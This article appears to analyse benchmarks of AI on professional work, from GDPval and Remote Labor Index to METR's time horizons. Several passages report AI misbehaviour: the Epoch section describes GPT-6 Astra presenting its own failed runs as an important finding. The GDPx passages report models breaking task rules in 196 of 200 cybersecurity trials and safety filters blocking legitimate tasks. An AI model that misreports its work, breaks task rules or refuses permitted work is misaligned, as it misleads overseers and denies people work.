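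The curve may also be so flat because models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. In one scenario, which graders said would take a week, a training specialist has to design a nine-month program for future managers at a company with 1,200 employees. A person spending a week on this would presumably write much more than 700 words, and would talk to the union and the shift supervisors first. The grader saw at best a good outline. Mertens and colleagues point out that a tight limit should hurt longer tasks most, which would make the curve steeper. But graders who see only short answers may also come to expect less, which would make it flatter.

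The success rate of the best models of each period on tasks of about an hour and a half rose steadily, from 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% in summer 2025. At that pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. If that pace continues, by 2030 models would produce usable answers to most of these tasks 88–97% of the time, and answers at least as good as an average worker's 85–96% of the time. Mertens and colleagues had projected 80–95% by 2029 in an earlier version of their paper, which used less data.

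The projection extends a trend from little more than a year of data over more than four years. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow down. But progress may be faster than they project. On GDPval, the best model's share of lost comparisons fell from 52% to 26% in eight months or less, much faster than their trend.

### From a brief to a grade

In one of the study's scenarios, a restaurant's payment system has failed at 5:45 p.m., and a waiter has to write three checks for a table of five. Food is taxed at 8% and alcohol at 10%. Appetizers are half price before 6 p.m., the manager has made the nachos free, and one guest has a $15 gift card. Checks A and C each include half of a $12 plate of calamari.

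At half price the calamari costs $6, so each of the two checks should show $3. One model got this right. Another charged $6 on both checks:

| | Correct answer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Check A | $59.84 | $63.08 |
| Check B | $8.76 | $8.76 |
| Check C | $9.84 | $13.08 |

The faulty answer is neat, applies both tax rates correctly, and handles the nachos and the gift card as instructed, but it overcharges the table by $6.48. Its grade depends on which question the grader is asked.

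A manager couldn't hand out these checks without changing them, so on the workers' scale the answer should get 6 at most and count as a failure. In a comparison like GDPval's, the grader would put it next to a real waiter's checks. It would lose to correct checks but might tie with checks that had the same mistake. The correct answer could also lose if the waiter's version was equally correct and easier to read. "As good as a professional" in GDPval therefore means that an expert did not prefer one particular professional's work to the AI's, though both may contain mistakes.

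A third method is to score the work against a rubric, a list of requirements it should meet. Suppose an invented rubric for this scenario has ten: three separate checks, separate subtotals for food and alcohol, the right tax on food, the right tax on alcohol, free nachos, the gift card, rounding to the cent, and the right total on each of the three checks. The faulty answer meets eight, so it scores 80%, or zero if a pass requires all ten.

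### Why the same model scores 81% and 27%

Published results differ greatly depending on which of those last two rules a test uses. Mercor, a company that runs many tests of professional work, scores its APEX-1 test by the first rule. The test has 400 assignments of the kind that investment bankers, management consultants, corporate lawyers and family doctors do. Experts wrote the rubrics and an AI judge applies them. In November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* showed Google's Gemini 4 Argon in first place with an average score of 81.1%.

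The same model also ranked first on Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal assignments from the legal AI company Harvey, but scored only 27.4%. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* explains that this figure is the share of attempts that pass, not an average score. In a related version of the test, Harvey LAB-AA, a deliverable must meet every requirement, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score to zero.

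A strict pass rule could produce the whole gap by itself. If a model meets each requirement 81.1% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of meeting six out of six is

$$0.811^6\approx 28\%.$$

With ten requirements, the chance falls to 12%. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster, so some deliverables are perfect and others have several faults. The two scores are still compatible. If 27.4% of a model's deliverables were perfect and the rest met 74% of their requirements on average, its average score would be 81.1%.

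The rule may not explain everything, because the assignments also differ. Harvey LAB's assignments take several steps and are all legal work, which also had the lowest success rate in the study by Mertens and colleagues. Only both an average score and a pass rate for the same deliverables would show how much each factor contributes.

The average score is more useful to a lawyer who will read the draft and can add a missing clause in a few minutes, while the pass rate is more useful to a client who plans to sign the lease unread. Neither figure compares AI with a human lawyer, who would probably also miss some requirements.

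Mercor has a commercial interest in such tests. According to its *Frontier data for frontier AI*, the five leading AI laboratories use its services, which include expert-written data and practice environments for training models. Mercor therefore ranks its customers' models and also sells those customers material that could help them do well on tests like its own. It keeps most of the APEX assignments private so that nobody can train on them, but a laboratory can still train on similar ones.

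Mercor also tests models on 213 of GDPval's public assignments, using an AI judge to score the work. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 88.3%, but this is an average score, so it can't be compared with the 74% from human experts. On an extended version with 132 new assignments, the same model gets 75.8%. The new assignments may be harder, or developers may have tuned their models to the public ones. These results also leave open how far AI judges can be trusted and how much work such tests cover.

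### Finding the facts, dealing with people and revising

In all these tests, the model gets a complete brief. The concierge's colleague, for example, had already written down the booking steps. In an office, working out what to do is often a large part of the job. A lawyer may need a long talk with a client before either of them knows that a lease is the right document.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this help matters. They cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the attached files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A 2026 model might do better, but the experiment shows that the score depends partly on how much detail the person writing the request provides.

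GDPval also leaves out work that depends on talking to people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. The MIT scenarios sometimes replace such work with a description of it. In one, a tutor has to help a dyslexic student revise an essay over a 30-minute video call, but the model only has to outline what it would do. A good outline is evidence that the model knows how to tutor, but not that it would notice when the student no longer understood.

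Some newer tests require the model to interact with another party. In τ³-Banking, a model deals with bank customers played by another AI and has to find the right procedure among about 700 documents. The best model in Mercor's results, Kimi K3.1 Pro, succeeds 59.8% of the time. Simulated customers make testing easier, but they are probably less confused and less angry than real ones.

GDPval also leaves out revision, since a model submits its work once, without client feedback. This may make AI look worse than it is in use, because a person can often get a better second draft by pointing out what is wrong with the first. Even without such feedback, GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers told it to check its files for errors and look at the finished pages, and picked the best of four attempts.

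But revising a document for someone with opposing interests is harder than fixing its layout. RedlineBench has models negotiate commercial contracts over four turns, marking up the document each time. In Mercor's results, Grok 4.7 has the best score, 49.5%. This is an average over the requirements, not a pass rate.

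## How often can AI finish a whole project to a professional standard?

A freelancer who designs a house may have to deliver floor plans, a 3D model and several views of the building. Even if each piece looks good on its own, the project can fail if they don't all show the same house. Since October 2025, researchers have released four tests that give AI whole projects or realistic stretches of office work. The best scores they have published range from 12% to 65%, but a higher score on one test than on another doesn't mean that AI finished more of the work.

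### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects for *Remote Labor Index* because they wanted realistic ones. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, advertised on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and paid $41 on average for a sample of past work. They discarded more than half of the samples and added some projects from elsewhere, which left them with 240, including video games, product designs, animations and data analyses. Each project has a brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished version. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200.

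Three human evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as satisfying the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had tried rubrics, but found that a design could meet every listed requirement and still look amateurish.

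The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, which is less reassuring than it sounds. At launch almost everything failed, and two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree in

$$0.975^2+0.025^2\approx 95\%$$

of cases. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that evaluators can recognize a borderline success. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex.

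When Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. On its leaderboard, GPT-5.5 later reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5, a model from mid-2026, reached 15.8%. Given the number of projects, chance could move Fable 5's score by about five percentage points either way, but the improvement since launch is far too large to be luck. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which would probably score higher.

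Manus's successes were worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991. That is 1.2% of the money for 2.5% of the projects, so it mostly succeeded on cheaper work. Mazeika and colleagues also calculate how much a client could save by using AI wherever it succeeds at a lower cost. They call this "autoflation":

$$1-\frac{\sum \min(\text{human cost},\ \text{AI cost})}{\sum \text{human cost}}.$$

When AI fails a project, the formula sets AI's cost to infinity, so it counts the freelancer's price but leaves out what the client spent on the failed attempt. Scale AI allowed each agent up to $30 per project, so trying all 240 could cost $7,200, over four times what Manus's successes were worth. At Fable 5's success rate, the completed projects would be worth about $22,750 if their prices were average, and letting AI try first starts to look sensible.

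The client would still have to find the failures. The evaluators needed an average of 11.4 minutes per project, but they could compare the work with a professional's version, which a real client wouldn't have.

### Specialist software and automatic scoring

The Remote Labor Index covers 23 kinds of freelance work, and people must judge every result. In June 2026, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, released *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a broader test with mostly automatic scoring. It covers 55 fields of digital work, which the team derived from O\*NET and the federal classification of occupations. More than 250 experts helped build the test, and contributors submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks.

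A task has to be a whole piece of work. Adding a color filter to a video is too small, but moving a running cheetah from one video into another is acceptable because it involves tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colors. The result also has to be checkable. Sun and colleagues would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters", but they accept reproducing an existing game, since a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. Requiring checkable results makes scoring cheap and consistent, but it also excludes much of the work that requires deciding what would be good, which AI may be worse at.

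An agent works on a remote computer for up to five hours and saves its results in a folder. A program then scores the results from 0 to 1, often after checking that they meet a required condition. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the rest is. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the finished part matches the design. For a minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, an AI judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

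Sun and colleagues report both the share of tasks with full marks and the average score, which gives partial credit. They divide the public tasks into three levels of difficulty. Two of the strongest combinations in the first results were GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software and Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code:

| Level | Tasks | GPT-5.5: full marks | GPT-5.5: average score | Fable 5: full marks | Fable 5: average score |
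|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% | 34.3% | 63.4% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% | 0% | 5.2% |

Across all levels, GPT-5.5 got full marks on 24.0% of tasks and Fable 5 on 22.0%. Their average scores were about 42% and 40%, weighted by the number of tasks at each level.

Results also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and workspace. Claude Opus 4.7 got full marks on 13.2% of tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, a rival product. But Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice among good harnesses.

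In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points and GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on the test's partial-credit measure, as IBTimes UK reported. GPT-6.2 Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard left out nine that used a fallback model. Those nine tasks are unlikely to explain the whole 5.5-point gap, because GPT-6.2 Astra would have had to score about 75 points higher on them than on the other 113.

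But a gain in partial credit doesn't show how many more tasks a model finishes. If Astra gained five points by doing slightly better on tasks it still failed, its share of full marks wouldn't have changed.

### A mock takeover with 2,000 files

GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, requires models to find the relevant facts themselves. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to search roughly 2,000 files, as a junior associate would, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Models have a default time limit of eight hours per task, which is not an estimate of how long a person would take.

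In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 11 fields where the best models should be most valuable, such as chip design, biology, finance and law, because they think many tasks already can't justify those models' price. Fourteen specialist data companies helped them make the 206 tasks. Choosing fields this way is reasonable for tracking where expensive models will be worth their price, but the test isn't meant to represent the economy, so a GDPx score doesn't measure the share of all office work that AI can do.

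Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12%, when the test launched on November 2. Gemini 4 Carbon got 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that every model scored zero in law and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. The 11 fields count equally, so Opus 5.5 must have averaged only about 14.7% in the other nine. By November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead.

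Safety filters stopped some models from doing tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the field that tries to make AI behave as intended), so a lost point doesn't always show that a model lacked the skill. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra would have led at launch. The distinction matters for measuring ability, though it may not matter to a company that wants the work done.

Opus 5.5's 12% score isn't strictly the share of tasks it finished, either. According to Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT*, the score is an average over three attempts, and some fields are marked pass-or-fail and others on a continuous scale. If some of the points came from partly finished work, the model finished less than 12% of the tasks.

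### Epoch tries to automate itself

Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks that its employees do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It judged the models' work by the standards it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

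Hong and colleagues concluded that if a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. For example, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to work with, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In November, Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met its standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of general ability (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

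However, Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because AI had already become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. That success rate was apparently high enough, perhaps because an employee can see at a glance that a chart is wrong.

The same model, Fable 5.1, failed when it had to design a graphic. Although Hong and colleagues gave it many examples of Epoch's style, it crammed so much information into one graph that it obscured the point. It could make a chart, but it was much worse at choosing what to leave out. An Epoch designer made a simple chart instead.

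Removing a task that AI has mastered also keeps the average down. Suppose the October average came from five equally weighted tasks, and the basic chart had stayed in as a sixth with a score of 100%. The average would have been

$$\frac{5\times65+100}{6}\approx 71\%.$$

A flat score on a test that keeps dropping solved tasks could therefore hide real progress.

### Why the scores range from 12% to 65%

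The four tests differ in at least four ways that affect the headline figure:

| Test | What the figure counts | Where the facts are | Typical products | Best figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | In the brief and files supplied | Designs, 3D models, video, audio | 15.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks with full marks | Mostly in the files supplied | Files from specialist software | 24.0% in the first results |
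| GDPx | Passes in some fields, partial credit in others | Spread through a simulated workplace | Technical, financial and legal work | 12% at launch |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Requirements met | Partly for the model to gather | Research plans, graphics, code, analyses | 65% in October |

The scoring rule alone can turn 65% into zero. Take two pilot experiments like the one that Astra ran, and an invented rubric with ten requirements:

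| Requirement | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a clear question | Met | Met |
| Tests relevant models | Met | Met |
| Uses a fair set of problems | Met | Missed |
| Gives the models enough room to answer | Missed | Met |
| Runs without software errors | Met | Met |
| Saves every result | Met | Met |
| Separates faults in the set-up from findings | Missed | Missed |
| Draws a conclusion that the results support | Missed | Missed |
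| Labels the chart correctly | Met | Met |
| Proposes a useful next step | Met | Missed |
| **Score** | **70%** | **60%** |

The average is 65%, but neither experiment is usable. Meeting 70% of the requirements doesn't mean 70% of the work is done. In Experiment 1, all three faults come from one bad setting. Somebody could correct it in a minute, but would then have to rerun the experiment and rewrite the conclusion.

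If AI averages 65% on ten projects scored with the same kind of rubric, it could have finished anywhere from none to six of them. Six perfect projects would contribute 60 of the 65 points, and the other four would together contribute five. Epoch judged that AI finished none of the October tasks. Under the Remote Labor Index's rule, the highest of the four headline figures would probably have been the lowest.

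Surge AI applied both scoring rules to the same answers in GDP.pdf, a set of 100 professional questions about long documents such as dosage tables and insurance papers. GPT-5.5 met 77% of the criteria but met all of them on only 25% of the questions, a gap due entirely to the scoring rule. On the questions it failed, the model still met about 69% of the criteria on average, so most of these answers were probably useful drafts. In Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, met every criterion on 33.4% of the questions.

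The choice of tasks can matter just as much. In Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 64.7% on the easiest level and 11.2% on the hardest, with the same scoring method. That difference is about as large as the one between Epoch's headline figure and GDPx's. Sun and colleagues set up the hardest level to contain tasks on which most agents get no full marks, so its near-zero pass rates don't show how much professional work is beyond AI. The easiest level has the opposite bias, because it consists of tasks that current agents can partly complete.

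Work is also harder when a model has to find the facts itself, as GPT-5 did on GDPval's shortened requests. Missing context probably contributes to the zeros in GDPx too. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 50–55% on business and legal tasks in Agents' Last Exam, whereas no model scored above zero on GDPx's legal tasks. But the two tests use different tasks and may score them differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from having to find the facts.

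Missing context can't be the main problem in the Remote Labor Index, because the brief and files contain enough information to do the project. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both that index and GDPval are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could automate the occupations from start to finish.

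A better explanation for the low scores in the Remote Labor Index is that many of its projects involve 3D models, video or interactive games, which the agents of 2025 had trouble checking. They did well on some other non-text projects, such as designing logos, making sound effects for a retro video game and separating a singer's voice from the music. A single image or sound is easier to get right than a 3D model of a building, which has to be consistent from every angle.

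In Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 in Codex did no better on tasks that don't require graphical software. It got full marks on 23.3% of the tasks that an agent can attempt with typed commands alone, compared with 24.0% of all the tasks, and the mix of difficulty levels was almost the same in both sets. This suggests that trouble using graphical software isn't the main reason for the low pass rate. The comparison concerns the tools an agent uses rather than what it produces, since an agent can also produce a 3D shape with typed commands.

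No experiment has varied all four factors one at a time, and the headline figures come from different models, so nobody can say how much of the 53-point gap between GDPx and Epoch each factor explains.

### How the projects go wrong

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that evaluators found in the agents' work in 2025. A deliverable could have more than one:

| Fault | Share of deliverables | Example |
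|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of eight seconds instead of eight minutes |
| Damaged or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes from one view to the next |

Many of these mistakes would be obvious to anyone who opened the file. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to the agents' inability to check their own work and fix it. Software that makes an agent open its files and look at them could catch an empty one, but it would help less when the agent can't tell that a drawing is bad.

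Sun and colleagues found a different pattern when they classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. In about three quarters of them, the agent misunderstood the task or chose the wrong approach. It often wrote an improvised script when a professional would have used specialist software. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly lacks knowledge of the field, not the ability to carry out steps. That fits the evidence, but an agent may also choose a script because it finds the specialist program hard to operate. Graphical software is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but most agents rarely used it.

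Astra's faulty experiment at Epoch is harder to catch than an empty file, because the report looked finished and only someone who checked the settings would know that its main finding was wrong. A client also can't tell from the product alone whether the agent followed instructions while making it. Tamindir reports that in GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

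## How long a task can AI complete, and how reliably?

Tests of whole projects are hard to compare because each has its own tasks and its own rule for success. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person. In early 2026 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours with a 50% success rate. For an 80% success rate, the task length drops to about 70 minutes.

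### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a probability of 50%. Length here means how long people take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurement works like this:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person seconds and others many hours. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
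2. Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, do most of the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.
3. The AI model attempts each task six times, with software that gives it tools.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
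5. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the task's length rises:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=k\,(\ln h-\ln t).$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/k}$. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, $k$ is about 0.6. The curve then predicts that Opus 4.6 succeeds on 81% of one-hour tasks, 60% of six-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

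METR's January 2026 note on the method's limits describes the horizon as the amount of human labor that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to work that takes people 12 hours, not to how long the model works alone. AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The labor must also form one connected task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour.

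The people whom METR times are also new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. An employee who already knows the code might need much less time.

### From 30 seconds to 12 hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the following 50% horizons for models up to Opus 4.6. The last row comes from *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus), which responds to METR's next record.

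| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | About 16 hours, the limit of what the tasks could measure |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. The horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year at the first rate and about 7 at the second.

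Some of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. METR had expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and changed or dropped some of the old ones. As a result, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. METR thinks the new set is better, and it probably is, but a one-month change in the doubling time doesn't mean much.

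A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 was within this 2-to-30-minute range. Gains since then have been harder to make, so the straight line on METR's chart may understate recent progress.

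### Why 80% is so much harder than 50%

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple account of how success falls with length. In Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an AI has the same chance of failing in every stretch of a task, however far it has got. The idea is that a task is a chain of steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, halving with each further 50% horizon:

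$$p=2^{-t/h}.$$

If $h$ is 12 hours, the model succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks, 25% of 24-hour tasks and 12.5% of 36-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is where $2^{-t/h}=0.8$, or $t=0.32h$, which is 3.9 hours. METR's estimate was 70 minutes, so the ratio between the two horizons is about ten to one instead of about three to one. The disagreement gets worse at higher success rates:

| Success required | Ord's constant failure rate | METR's fitted curve |
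|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |

The last two figures in the right-hand column extend the curve further than the data justify. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result. But the 80% figure alone shows that Opus 4.6 fails on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts. It also does better on long tasks than that rate predicts. Ord has since changed his mind, and concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the chance of failure probably falls as a task proceeds.

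This could happen because the early steps are the riskiest, for instance if the agent has to choose an approach then. It could also happen because tasks differ. Suppose an AI can't do some tasks, whatever their length, and almost never fails at others. It fails early on the tasks it can't do, so the runs that continue are mostly on tasks it does well. The average failure rate then falls over time even if the risk of failure doesn't fall within any single task.

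METR's repeated runs support the second explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six attempts on only about one task in 64, and failed all six on about one in 64. So failures are concentrated in particular tasks and don't simply accumulate with time.

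The ten-to-one ratio is weaker evidence for this. Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar ratio, with horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. But the ratio was only about five to one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper. It may be about four to one for Mythos Preview, since Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts that model's 80% horizon at four hours. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found also distorts the ratio, because a small change in reliability there can move an 80% horizon by many minutes.

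### Which tasks can people hand over unchecked?

When an AI's successes cluster on certain tasks, people who know which tasks those are can check less of its work. Suppose 90 two-hour tasks divide as GPT-5's did: the AI always succeeds on 30, never succeeds on 30, and succeeds half the time on the other 30. It would complete 45 on average. Someone who knows which tasks are which can delegate the first 30 without checking them, do the second 30 by hand, and check only the last 30. Without that knowledge, they would have to check all 90.

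A second attempt at the 45 failed tasks would succeed on only seven or eight, all of them in the mixed group. If every task had a 50% chance of success, a second attempt would succeed on 22 or 23.

Marcus objects that a graph that requires only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. He is right that the 12-hour figure is little help in judging whether AI can work unchecked. The 80% figure is little help either, since few employers would accept one wrong result in five if they couldn't tell which one was wrong. But an AI that averages 80% may hardly ever fail at some kinds of work. To identify those, an employer needs results for each kind of task, which a horizon doesn't provide.

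### A shortage of long tasks

METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates the interval by resampling its tasks at random many times and measuring how much the estimate changes. The estimate changes a lot because the model fails so few of the tasks. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the first estimate for the model from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

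The interval makes forecasts very imprecise. At a doubling every 131 days, the task length AI can handle would grow from 12 hours to a working month, or 160 hours, in about 16 months. It would take five or six months if the true starting point was 66 hours, and nearly 22 months if it was 5 hours. Opus 4.6 was clearly better than its predecessors, but the data can't show whether progress sped up when it came out.

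Of the 228 tasks in the January set, only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The other 26 lengths are estimates. By May METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more, and 50 such tasks with two people each would cost at least $800,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks off from their jobs to do it.

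The measured horizons also depend on who was timed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. This is a good reason to distrust the exact lengths, but a weaker reason to distrust the trend. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

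Scores also depend heavily on how METR counts solutions that a task disallows, as METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged.

Estimates for newer models are mainly indirect. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal index of ability to estimate that the best available models have time horizons of 30 to 40 hours. This assumes that the past relationship between such indexes and METR's horizons still holds for tasks well beyond the lengths at which anyone has checked it.

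### METR's update of November 2026

METR had already begun to rely on other evidence. When it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, METR (2026) used five tasks meant to show whether the model could speed up AI research. One was a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with a limited budget. Another tested reasoning about concepts, using a collection of rated arguments.

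On November 20, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR changed its method by adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended tasks that call for judgment.

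Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. The models are weaker at judgment than at coding, at least in these two kinds of research work. Designing a test that METR's own staff would want to use takes specialist skill, so the models' failure at it doesn't show that AI lacks the judgment ordinary office work requires.

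Adding long or open-ended tasks makes the horizon harder to measure. If METR has to estimate how long people would take on the long tasks, any error in the estimates carries over to the horizon. For example, counting 50-hour tasks as 100-hour tasks makes the horizon look twice as long. If a task is open-ended, such as designing something useful, no program can score the answer. Experts have to read it, which is slow, and they may disagree.

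METR's original tasks may also overstate AI's ability, because they all have checkable results, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI's abilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to verify. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

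### Do the results carry over to other work?

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon 100 times shorter than the 12 hours for software would be about seven minutes, so the software figure is nearly useless for guessing how long a task AI could complete in a field like property law. Task length may not even be a good measure of difficulty in such fields, because when workers graded AI's answers to ordinary job tasks, success fell only slightly as tasks got longer.

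*BRIDGE* (2026) points out that METR's figures for other fields depend on strong assumptions, because nobody newly timed people on each test. It proposes predicting how long people would take from how well AI models perform. This would be far cheaper, but it assumes that tasks that are hard for AI take people a long time. That assumption can be badly wrong, as with reading analog clocks, which is hard for AI but quick for people.

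Even within software, results on tidy tasks overstate what AI can do. In the first version of its paper, METR found that AI performed much worse on "messier" tasks. Witkin lists some ways METR's tasks differ from real ones, all of which METR had disclosed: a program scores every task, no other people or AI agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes carry a penalty. In later work, METR found that AI's success rate dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than only by automatic tests.

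*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, for reasons such as poor code quality or ignoring the project's conventions. If maintainers did this at every task length, AI's work would never be acceptable more than half the time, so it would have no 50% horizon by their standard. But that standard is too harsh for comparing AI with people, because maintainers reject some human work too.

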